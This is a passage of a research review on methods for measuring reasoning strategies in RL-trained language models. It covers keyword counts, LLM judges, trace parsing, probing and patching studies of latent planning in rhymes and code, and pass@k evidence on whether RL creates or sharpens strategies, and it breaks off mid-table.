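Researchers can look for strategies by counting words from a set list in a model's written reasoning, as DeepSeek's researchers did to track reflection in R1-Zero. The method takes little effort, is easy to repeat and works on any number of traces. But the count can include cases where a model writes "let me check" and then checks nothing, and it can miss checks that use none of the listed words.

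While training DeepSeek-Math-7B, Zeng and colleagues tracked seven words and phrases, including "recheck", "wait", "alternatively" and "however". These stayed rare throughout, but labels assigned by another language model showed a clear rise in behaviours such as verification. Many of the labelled passages that the researchers read contained none of the seven expressions. In one, DeepSeek-Math-7B recalculated a dot product and two magnitudes before using them to find an angle.

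Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, used phrases to separate planning from execution. They count "let's try a different approach" as planning and "so we add 5 to both sides" as execution. They built their list of planning phrases automatically:

1. They extracted sequences of three to five words from a large collection of successful solutions.
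2. They used software to group sequences with similar meanings.
3. They kept the 20% of groups that appeared in the most solutions.

Tokens in phrases that recurred across problems counted as planning, and all other tokens counted as execution. The reasoning was that planning phrases recur, while calculations differ from problem to problem.

The researchers then followed eight models through reinforcement learning. Early on, most of the models quickly became more confident in their execution tokens, meaning that they gave those tokens higher probabilities. Later, the planning phrases became more varied. The measure of variety was entropy,

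$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of phrase $i$ among all the planning phrases. With logarithms to base 2, four equally common phrases give an entropy of 2, while one phrase with a 97% share and three with 1% each give about 0.24. As entropy rose, responses grew longer and accuracy improved. Wang and colleagues conclude that models first learn to carry out steps reliably and then improve mainly by exploring new strategies.

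The graphs show that the models used more varied planning language, not that they made better plans. A common phrase also isn't necessarily a plan. Randomly removing 30% of the phrases didn't change the overall pattern, but the remaining phrases would still share the biases of the selection process. AZR's seven numbered comments would probably count mostly as execution, because they name concrete operations such as adding up the odd numbers. A model could therefore write a plan comment before every line of code and still show little planning by this measure.

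Wang and colleagues also tested whether the phrases matter by changing the training algorithm. In GRPO, every token in a response gets the same score $A$. Their version adds $0.2|A|$ to the score of each planning token, so a score of 1 becomes 1.2 and a score of −1 becomes −0.8. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 31.0% accuracy with their version and 24.9% with ordinary GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 8.3% with their version and 8.9% with ordinary GRPO. The phrases seem to mark something useful, at least in the Qwen models. But the modified algorithm directly favours planning language, so if the resulting models use more of it, they have been rewarded for doing so.

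### Measuring length

Response length is even easier to measure than word frequency, but it reveals less about what the model is doing. Harder questions, a higher length limit and GRPO's treatment of long wrong answers can all make responses longer. Zeng and colleagues found another cause in Mistral-7B-v0.1, which often wrote incoherent text in a mixture of languages until it hit the length limit. To catch such cases, they tracked the share of responses that hit the limit and separately measured the average length of the others.

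Response length and strategy can change independently, even when responses end normally. Most of the Qwen2.5 models wrote longer responses after training without showing more self-reflection. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy rose from 37.2% to 59.5%, while the length of its finished responses barely changed.

### Labelling by a language model

Researchers can also give each trace to a second language model, known as a judge, with definitions of the behaviours to look for. The judge can recognise when the first model is checking its work, whatever wording that model uses.

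Zeng and colleagues used this method on ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. They trained each on about 8,000 maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They prompted the models to reason step by step but didn't mention checking or considering cases.

The judge was GPT-4o, which looked for four behaviours:

- backtracking, or changing an approach after finding an error or dead end
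- verification, or systematically checking intermediate results
- subgoal setting, or breaking a problem into smaller steps
- enumeration, or exhaustively considering several cases or possibilities

Zeng and colleagues adapted this list from Gandhi and colleagues' study of Qwen and Llama models, replacing "backward chaining" (working backwards from the goal) with enumeration, which suited their tasks better. They asked GPT-4o to name each behaviour it found and give an example from the trace, or return an empty list if it found none. They then calculated the share of responses containing each behaviour at different points in training, using olympiad-level problems from OlympiadBench. The accuracy figures in the table are averages over six maths benchmarks.

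| Base model | Change in labelled behaviours | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Subgoal setting rose four- to fivefold, with smaller rises in verification and enumeration | 12.1% → 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same pattern as the 0.5B model | 18.5% → 36.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Enumeration and verification rose three- to fourfold | 10.6% → 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Enumeration and verification rose three- to fourfold | 11.3% → 29.2% |
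| Mistral-Small-24B | Verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50%, and enumeration also rose | 27.6% → 49.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Common from the start, with little change | 40.3% → 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Common from the start, with little change | 45.9% → 61.9% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | Rare throughout | 5.3% → 18.6% |

The results for Llama, DeepSeek-Math and Mistral-Small are good evidence that outcome-only reinforcement learning can make enumeration and verification more common without demonstrations, direct rewards or hints in the prompt. But the results for Qwen2.5-7B cast doubt on whether these behaviours emerged through AZR's training, because one of AZR's main versions started from that model, which may already have used them often. AZR's tasks and prompts are different, so this needs testing on AZR itself.

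Accuracy can rise without these behaviours, as it did for Mistral-7B-v0.1. Most of the model's gain came from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, where its score rose from 21.2% to 75.0%.

Zeng and colleagues also found that demonstrations could suppress the behaviours. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on short worked solutions before its reinforcement learning. With 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model did not come to use enumeration, verification and backtracking as often as the model trained directly from the base. With 500 steps, enumeration and verification declined later in reinforcement learning.

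The researchers' prompt for the judge, GPT-4o, may have inflated some of the figures. It included an instruction to "actively identify and emphasize" beneficial behaviours, which could lead GPT-4o to report them where they were weak or absent. The prompt also included the trace but not the original problem, so GPT-4o couldn't always tell whether a check made sense.

Response length also complicates the results, because a response counted if it contained a behaviour even once. If every stretch of 300 tokens has a 10% chance of containing a check, a 1,200-token response has about a 34% chance of containing at least one. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses grew from around 300 to over 1,200 tokens, so length alone could produce a rise of about the reported size, even if the model were no more likely to check its work at any given point.

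### Do judges agree with people?

Zeng and colleagues read the passages that GPT-4o had labelled, which can reveal false labels but not behaviours that GPT-4o missed. To find both kinds of error, people have to label a random sample of traces without seeing GPT-4o's labels.

Simple percentages can make agreement look better than it is. Suppose a person and a judge each find enumeration in five of 100 traces, but only one trace is on both lists. They agree on 92 traces, but in 91 of those neither finds enumeration. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.16.

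Agreement also varies between categories, as it did when Pan and colleagues had a model label code comments, so a judge that labels verification accurately may still label enumeration poorly. Errors could become more common as traces get longer, so people need to check samples from both before and after training.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each failed answer to one of four causes, then grouped the causes into planning errors and other errors. Planning errors fell more than other errors during training. But GPT-4o had to choose one cause even if an answer contained both a bad plan and a wrong calculation. The comparison also depends on how common each kind of error was at the start. If planning errors fell from 60 to 30 and other errors from 20 to 10, planning errors would have fallen by more, but both would have halved.

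*SPIRAL* (2025) uses labels to study whether a strategy that a language model learns in games carries over to maths. The models learn by playing tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and a negotiation game. One model plays both sides and receives a reward of −1, 0 or 1 at the end of each game, as *Stratagem* (2026) explains. In poker, for example, the model can first set out what happens if it folds, then consider its other options.

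| Pattern late in training | Games | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case analysis | 72% | 71% |
| Expected value calculation | 78% | 28% |
| Pattern recognition | 35% | 45% |

*SPIRAL* reports similar rates of case-by-case analysis in games and maths late in training, and presents this as almost perfect transfer from games to maths. The similarity isn't enough to establish transfer, since the model might have been splitting maths problems into cases from the start. The important figure is how much the rate in maths rose during training. Labelling reasoning as case-by-case analysis also doesn't show whether it covers every case. A player facing a bet in simplified poker can only fold or call, so covering every option is easy, but a maths proof can fail because of one missing case.

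### Rebuilding the structure of a trace

A more detailed method is to divide a trace into steps, label each one and record how they connect. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) describes earlier work that labelled individual steps as reading, planning, implementation, exploration or verification. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) similarly uses eight main types of step, but cautions that these labels describe the written reasoning and not everything the network computes.

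Connecting the steps of a response in a tree can distinguish enumeration from trial and error. In the AZR trace where the model looks for two numbers with a product of 10, the tree would have ten branches, which cover every possible pair. In the trace where it looks for a list and a target, the tree would have three branches, one for each printed guess, although there are infinitely many possible inputs. A yes-or-no label for the whole response would not show this difference.

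*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) applies a much broader classification to about 192,000 traces from 18 models. The researchers also collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud. The classification's 28 elements include verification, backtracking, working backwards and choosing a strategy. Enumeration and trial and error, two of the strategies reported in AZR, are not separate elements, so the classification can't measure them directly.

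The researchers also mapped how the elements follow one another. Models used nearly all the elements that people did, but they most often started building a solution before working out what the problem involved. In successful traces, both people and models tended to identify the important features and constraints first. When the researchers instructed the strongest models to follow the structure of successful traces, their accuracy on loosely defined problems rose by 9.7 percentage points, but weaker models got worse. Following these structures therefore seems to help strong models, although they may also have benefited from being told what to consider.

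A well-organised reasoning trace can still be wrong. Li and colleagues found that people's incorrect traces became incoherent, while models' remained highly coherent. Researchers have to check a step against something outside the trace to find out whether it is true.

### Testing the methods on a Llama trace

In the AZR Llama model's trace about the word "cookie", the reasoning is incoherent but the answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues present the trace as an example of "clear state-tracking behavior", meaning that the model keeps track of a program's values as the program runs.

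The program returns True if the first four characters of a string spell "code" and False otherwise. The input "cookie" starts with "cook", so the output is False.

Counting words gives misleading results. The trace would count as slightly reflective because it contains "however", one of the seven expressions that Zeng and colleagues tracked. It also contains "checks", but only in a description of what the program does. A list of state-tracking words would be no more reliable, because the trace contains "assigns" and "set to" twice each even though the values are wrong.

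A judge's output would depend on its instructions. Zeng and colleagues' prompt doesn't mention state tracking, but GPT-4o might label the "however" passage as backtracking, since the trace changes from True to False there. If the prompt included state tracking, a judge could easily apply that label, because the trace goes through the program line by line and assigns values to variables. A judge that also received the program might detect the mistakes, especially if the prompt included an instruction to check each value.

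Comparing each statement with what Python really does gives a much clearer result.

| Statement in the trace | What happens in Python | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| The variable `curr_index` doesn't affect the output | The output is the same whatever string it contains | Yes |
| `curr_index` contains "codecandide" | It contains "code" | No |
| The slice taken from "cookie" is "code" | It is "cook" | No |
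| The comparison with "code" succeeds | It fails | No |
| The program continues after a successful comparison | It would immediately return True | No |
| The first position of the input has no value | It contains "c" | No |
| The output is False | The output is False | Yes |

The string "codecandide" appears nowhere in the program or its input. The trace also gives the program's output as both True and False, which is a contradiction. The trace is at best a failed attempt at state tracking. The correct answer is weak evidence of anything more, because only two outputs were possible.

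Another AZR trace passes the same test. The program in this trace finds the longest stretch of a list that contains at most two different values. For the list [1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1], the model goes through the positions one at a time and records how often each value occurs in the current stretch. It writes 12 sets of counts after the empty one at the start, and all 12 match a real run of the program, as does its answer of 4. But the trace contains none of Zeng and colleagues' seven expressions, so it would rank below the Llama trace by their word count.

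Checking against Python only works for statements Python can evaluate, and someone still has to match the trace's wording to the program's variables. It also can't show whether the model used the written steps to reach its answer. Finding that out would require changing the steps or examining the network's internal activations.

### How to test a claim that a strategy emerged

AZR's inversion tasks are a good place to test such a claim, because Python can run every input that the model proposes. A study of trial and error on these tasks could work as follows:

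1. Before reading any traces, the researchers define the strategy. A trace might qualify if the model proposes an input, simulates the program, rejects the input because the output is wrong, and proposes a different one. They also settle borderline cases, such as a model that rejects an input without simulating the program.
2. They give the same set of tasks to the trained model and the base model it started from, with the same prompt, sampling settings and length limit.
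3. They draw traces at random from each model and report how often the strategy occurs, with a margin of error. With 400 traces, a frequency of 10% has a margin of about three percentage points either way.
4. Two people label some of the traces without knowing which model wrote them. A judge labels the rest only if it agrees well with both people on this particular strategy.
5. Software runs the program on every proposed input and compares the real output with the one in the trace. The researchers report how often the model attempts the strategy separately from how often its simulations are correct.

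If a strategy appears in none of 300 sampled traces from the base model, the model could still use it in up to about 1% of its responses. Even a frequency of 0.1% could matter in training. Zeng and colleagues generated 8,192 responses at each step, so a strategy that rare would appear about eight times per step, and training could reinforce it whenever it led to a correct answer.

Suppose the base model uses trial and error in 8% of its traces and the trained model in 45%, and both simulate the program correctly 90% of the time. This would be strong evidence that training made the strategy more common. If the base model already used it in 43% of traces, the claim that it emerged through training would be wrong, even if the trained model solved more tasks. If the frequency rose to 45% but the trained model got most of the simulated outputs wrong, it would have learned to write something that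 looks like a search without being able to test its guesses reliably.

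## Planning inside the network before anything is written

A trace shows only the plans that a model writes down. When AZR wrote a comment about multiplying the odd numbers, it may have chosen that step while writing the comment or earlier. Researchers call it latent planning when a network represents a later part of its output, and uses that representation, before writing that part.

### How a model could plan while writing one token at a time

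A language model outputs one token at a time, but it computes much more than that token. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes these through a stack of layers. Attention layers copy information from earlier positions to later ones, while other layers process each position separately. The activations at one position can therefore hold information that doesn't help predict the next token but helps predict one several tokens later.

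Suppose a model has to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A model that improvises writes a plausible second line word by word and looks for a rhyme only at the end. By then, its earlier words may have left no rhyme that makes sense. A model that plans represents a rhyme such as "rabbit" at the line break, then chooses words that lead to it, such as "like a starving".

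*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) requires a latent plan to involve both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that reads "The capital of Texas" may immediately represent "Austin", and this may cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" before the capital's name whatever that name was, so there is no backward planning.

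### How to tell whether a model uses what it represents

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict a piece of information from a network's activations. If a probe can predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, those activations contain information about the rhyme, but the model may not be using it.

A probe can find information that a network doesn't use. For example, a toy network that outputs whether a two-digit number is even could copy both digits in its first layer, even though only the last digit affects the output. A probe on that layer could identify the tens digit every time. But if researchers took the tens digit's activations from a run on 78 and put them into a run on 38, the output would still be "even".

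A probe can also predict a future token that the model hasn't planned. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict from the activations at 4 that 8 will come two numbers later, but the model only has to add 2 each time.

To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change the model's activations. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run into another and see whether the output changes. They can also suppress or strengthen a feature, a pattern of activity that seems to stand for one concept, such as the word "rabbit". Or they can add a steering vector, typically the average difference between the activations on two kinds of text.

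These tests can mislead too. A model may respond to information that researchers insert at a position even if it doesn't normally rely on that position. A large change may also just disrupt the network. Researchers therefore need to check that the text the model then writes still makes sense, and that equally large changes to unrelated activations don't have the same effect.

### The rhyme experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku

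The best-known evidence of latent planning comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025). The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from their employer, Anthropic. They trained a second network with 30 million features to reproduce part of Haiku's computation, and used it to trace which features contributed to each word.

Haiku completed the couplet about the carrot with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers, who had expected improvisation, found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" had activated both. The "rabbit" features contributed to the last word. They also contributed to the word "like" by activating other features that typically come before comparisons.

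The researchers then changed these features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote about a powerful habit instead. They also suppressed both candidate words and injected a feature for "green" at different positions, one at a time. This affected the last word only when done at the line break.

To see how general the effect was, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which Haiku had originally followed with a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it leads naturally to its last word, so the injected feature seems to have shaped the whole line. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which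 suggests the feature may represent the animal more than the exact word.

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Haiku may not have planned the others, or the second network may have lacked the right features. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Haiku can plan a rhyme, but it doesn't show how often Haiku does so.

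### A smaller model on the same couplet

Outside researchers can't examine Haiku's activations, so they study models whose developers publish the weights. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the same first line to a version of Google's Gemma-2-2B trained to follow instructions, and it wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

They count a feature as evidence of planning if it meets two criteria:

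1. The feature directly promotes a token that the model writes later.
2. Suppressing the feature at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

If a feature affects the later token only when the model is about to write it, they call this improvisation.

No feature met both criteria on the couplet. Features promoting "habit" mattered only at the last word. Gemma-2-2B seems to have combined features for sounds such as "et" with features for compulsion activated by "had to grab", and "habit" happens to fit both. A good rhyme therefore isn't evidence of planning, even when the whole line leads up to it.

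This result comes from a single couplet. A feature meets the first criterion only if it promotes the exact word that the model goes on to write, so the test could miss a vaguer plan to end on a certain sound.

### Planning in larger models

Gemma-2-2B may be too small to plan. Hanna and Ameisen tested this idea on five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, starting with plans that reach only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an accountant". The choice of "an" over "a" depends on a word that the model hasn't written yet.

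All the models wrote "a" in most of the cases that called for it. The 0.6B and 1.7B models also wrote "a" in every case that called for "an". Larger models did better on the "an" cases, but only the 14B model got more than 80% of them right.

The researchers then looked for features that represented the planned word, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made "an" less likely where the model had been right. Multiplying them by five where the model had been wrong made "an" much more likely, even in the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying randomly chosen features didn't help. The mid-sized models therefore had a rudimentary planning mechanism, but it was often too weak to change the output. None of these changes had much effect on "a", presumably because it is more common and the model can write it without a plan.

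In another task, the model had to continue "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" with "is 1". The models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could compute the answer but didn't use it in time to choose the verb, so they produced sentences such as "there are 1 dog".

Rhyming couplets require planning much further ahead. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, it had features that represented the rhyme's sound. Near the end of the second line, other features represented that the line was about to finish, and these caused the model to attend back to the first line and retrieve the sound.

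Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the sound features and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The 14B model then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme also changed, but not in a way that set up the new rhyme. When they removed the last word of the line and had the model fill it in while still steering it towards the new rhyme, the rewritten line was no better than the original at leading to that rhyme.

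The researchers found signs of shorter plans in a minority of couplets, where the larger models had an active feature for a particular word, such as "night", shortly before writing a phrase such as "in the night". They conclude that planning several tokens ahead is rare even in the 14B model.

### Does every model plan its rhymes?

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They reach a much bolder conclusion, calling implicit planning, their term for latent planning, a "universal mechanism".

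Researchers sorted first lines into ten groups by rhyme and averaged the model's activations on 85 lines from each group. They subtracted one group's average from another's to get a steering vector, which they added at the last word of a new first line. Without steering, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Most models produced the new rhyme under steering about as often as they rhymed without it.

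To check for backward planning, the researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, and had the model fill in the missing word. If "And stood for years, enduring every" still leads to "trick", the words before the rhyme must have helped to set it up. All the models chose a word from the right rhyme group more often than chance. A line's subject can't easily explain this, as it might if a line about birds led to "sing", because the steered lines followed the same first lines as the ordinary ones and led to their new rhymes about as reliably as the ordinary lines led to the old ones.

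*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) examines where in the text the model keeps the rhyme. The paper distinguishes a planning-compatible representation, where a probe can read the rhyme much better than at other positions, from a causally active planning site, where patching the activations redirects the rhyme. Ma and Rui tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

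Their probes could detect the rhyme at the line break, and the signal was strongest in the largest model of each family. The researchers then took activations from a line ending in one word, such as "fear", and patched them into the model while it processed a line ending in another, such as "fright". They used five pairs of lines and 20 completions for each. The table shows how often the model used the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

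| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B had a causally active planning site at the line break. When Ma and Rui patched one layer at a time, the effect of patching at the last word dropped sharply around layer 30, just as the effect at the line break rose. The line-break effect peaked at 63% (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). They traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the units within attention layers that move information between positions. Patching the path through these heads reproduced 90% of the peak effect, while patching random sets of heads had no effect.

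Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B resemble the toy network with the unused tens digit. A probe can read the rhyme from their activations at the line break, but changing those activations has almost no effect on their output. Size alone can't explain why Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large.

### Why the rhyme experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. The model has to rhyme with the last word of the first line, so replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is close to changing the model's input. Even a model that improvises would then end on a different rhyme, so successful steering at this position is poor evidence of planning. Maar and colleagues' case depends mainly on their test with the missing last word.

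The line break is a better place to test for planning because it contains no word to rhyme with. If patching it changes the rhyme, the network must have moved information about the rhyme there and used it later. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break in only two of the models they tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. This fits Ma and Rui's results, since they didn't test Gemma2. But Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so their patching doesn't show whether the network also used this information to choose words that lead up to the rhyme.

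The harder conflict is over the Qwen models, in which Maar and colleagues found backward planning and Hanna and Ameisen found very little. Their methods differ in two ways that might explain this. Hanna and Ameisen changed only the features their software identified as rhyme features, and they acknowledge that it missed many. Maar and colleagues' steering vectors included everything that differed on average between two groups of lines. Hanna and Ameisen also kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, which may have pushed it to the new rhyme regardless of what the rest of the line contained.

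Maar and colleagues' test also detects preparation that starts just before the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, they found two attention heads that carried 59–93% of the steering effect in four couplets. These heads could read the rhyme throughout the second line, but they usually influenced word choice only near the end of the line.

Most of these results would make sense if models kept the rhyme's sound available from the start and prepared for it only in the last few words, which would be a modest form of planning. Haiku went further when it chose a particular word, "rabbit", at the line break and built most of a line around it.

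### Planning in code

Nainani and colleagues also applied their two criteria to code, using 60 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection that the instruction-trained Gemma-2-2B could solve. They identified planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. Some of these were ambiguous because the later token already appeared in the prompt, or because suppressing a feature produced nonsense.

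In one exercise, the model has to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. It starts by writing `digits` so it can sort the list. A feature promoting "sort" is already active at the tab before this word. When the researchers suppressed it, the model started with `max_num =` instead, never sorted the digits and failed the tests. This is convincing evidence of planning, although the plan reaches only a couple of tokens ahead.

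A longer plan appears in an exercise on sorting pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python, as in `key=lambda x: x[1]`. While the model was choosing the comma before `key`, eight tokens before the "1", a feature promoting "1" was active. Without this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, so the program didn't specify which element to sort by.

The third case is less convincing. Tetrahedral numbers count the balls in a triangular pyramid, and the model computes them with the formula `(n*(n+1)*(n+2))//6`. Nainani and colleagues trace the plan for the 2 in this formula to a feature at the word "find" in the prompt. This word is the 18th token in the model's input, and almost all the tokens before it belong to the prompt's standard introduction. What the model is supposed to find is therefore probably stated only after this word, and activations can't depend on later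 tokens. Suppressing the feature did make the model stop using the formula, but the feature can hardly have been a plan for this exercise.

The researchers also compared the instruction-trained model with its base model. The base model solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning exercises. The instruction-trained model solved all 24 because the researchers had chosen only exercises that it could solve. The planning exercises may also be harder than the improvisation exercises.

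On the tetrahedral numbers, the base model had features promoting the correct "2" and others promoting a minus sign, which led to a wrong formula. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the minus sign, it wrote the correct formula. On the largest-number exercise, the base model planned to use "max" and never sorted the digits. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning helps a model choose between plans but doesn't create its ability to plan.

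None of these rhyme and code experiments tests whether a plan held in activations leads to a plan comment or to trial and error in the text. Nainani and colleagues' targets are single tokens such as "1" and "sort", much smaller than a seven-step method. Their approach could be adapted to AZR's seven-step program by looking for a feature for multiplication that is active before the comment for step 4. If suppressing that feature changed both the comment and the code below it, the comment would reflect a choice already made in the network. If only the comment changed, the code would have another source.

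A similar test could examine AZR's guesses on inversion tasks. A probe might be able to read the input the model eventually accepts before the model writes its first guess. Patching could then show whether this information influences the final answer. If it does, the failed guesses in between may contribute little to the search.

### How far ahead a model can plan without writing

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used probes to look for a plan of the whole solution at the first words of a reasoning trace, on 12 kinds of task. They tested Qwen3-32B and a 7B model they had trained on these tasks with GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero.

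In one task, the models decide whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence, counting through the digits in writing. After the 7B model had counted all but the last digit, a probe could predict its final answer only 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. After the last digit, the probe's accuracy rose to 97%. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 51% to 94%. If the models had worked out the answer internally at the start, the probe should have been able to predict it much earlier.

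On general knowledge questions, the probes could often predict the answer from the first few tokens of the trace. But these early predictions were correct less often than the answers Qwen3-32B gave when it had to respond without reasoning. Xu and colleagues therefore interpret the early signal as a rough impression of the answer rather than a finished plan.

Probe results are limited evidence, because a failed probe may have missed information that the network stores in another form, and a successful one doesn't show that the model uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning may put more pressure on models to plan than pretraining does. In pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", whereas in reinforcement learning it has to continue from its own mistake. Yet the probes found no sign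 of planning far ahead in the 7B model, which had gone through reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, measured the number of planning steps directly. They used star-shaped networks of numbered points, in which several branches of equal length lead from a centre. The model sees the list of connections and the point at the end of one branch, and has to name the first point on that branch. Suppose one branch runs from the centre, 5, through 8 and 2 to 9, and another from 5 through 1 and 7 to 4. If the target is 9, the model has to trace it back to 2, then 8, then the centre, so the answer is 8. Longer branches need more steps, and the model can't write any of them down.

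The training data gave only the correct final answers, and each model was trained on branches of a single length. A model that could trace only part of a branch still had to guess the answer.

| Model | How it learned the task | Most steps with better-than-chance answers |
|---|---|---|
| Small network with 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Further training | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training | 5 |
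| GPT-5.4, March 2026 version | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

These figures are generous, since a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one branch count. Larger models handled many branches much better than the small network did, but they gained only a few steps in depth. The researchers couldn't train GPT-5.4 on the puzzles, so its true limit may be higher.

The main obstacle seems to be discovering the method. Models trained directly on puzzles with six, seven or eight steps never did better than chance, but the best models trained on shorter puzzles could then handle up to eight steps without further practice. Models taught to write out the path backwards from the target solved 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates. Researchers had earlier taught small networks to search at least 15 steps ahead without writing out the steps, by mixing easy puzzles with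 hard ones.

AZR's proposer writes tasks at many levels of difficulty, so its training might provide a similar ladder from easy to hard problems. But AZR can also write its steps down, and a correct answer earns the same reward with or without them. If a long silent method is hard to discover, training would tend to favor writing out the work.

These limits are also relevant to AZR's sum-product puzzle, where the model gave the right pair of numbers without writing out a search. A hidden search would have needed several rounds of arithmetic on many pairs, with each round depending on the one before. If a model as strong as GPT-5.4 has trouble following a simple path beyond seven steps, AZR more likely remembered the answer than searched for it internally. The comparison is loose, however, because a network can examine many pairs at once, and ordinary puzzles often have shortcuts that star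 graphs are designed to exclude.

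## Whether training creates the strategies or brings them out

Researchers disagree about what outcome-only reinforcement learning adds to a base model. Some think it creates new strategies. Others think the model learned the strategies in pretraining and that reinforcement learning only makes it use them more often, which they call sharpening.

The argument that training creates the strategies draws on game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which started with little more than the rules and found strong strategies by playing. A language model that makes hundreds of thousands of attempts might similarly find a useful combination of steps by chance, earn a reward for it and build on it later. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that many people believe models acquire new reasoning patterns this way, including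 enumeration.

The case for sharpening starts from the training algorithm, which can reinforce only what the model writes. A Go player chooses among a few hundred moves at most, while a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at every step. Almost every random sequence of tokens is nonsense, so the model earns rewards only because pretraining steers it towards sensible text. Yue and colleagues argue that the same steering makes it hard for the model to find anything very different from the text pretraining favours.

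### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

Most of the evidence uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$.

Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample a larger number of answers, $n$, count the correct ones, $c$, and calculate

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

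The fraction is the share of groups of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. Suppose two of ten answers are correct and $k$ is 3. There are 120 possible groups of three, and 56 of them contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. With the observed success rate of 0.2, the simpler formula gives 0.49. Its estimates are too low on average.

The model with the higher average over a set of problems can change with $k$. Suppose a base model solves one problem with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.02, and training changes these probabilities to 0.95 and 0.

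| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.475 |
| 7 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem, which the base model would probably solve in 100 attempts. If reinforcement learning created new abilities, the trained model should solve problems that the base model can't solve however often it tries.

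### Base models catch up

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, coding and visual problems, giving both versions the same prompt without worked examples. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models generally caught up when both had tens or hundreds of attempts, and then overtook them. On the maths benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

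The researchers also followed Qwen2.5-7B through training with GRPO. The table shows the percentage of olympiad-level problems it solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
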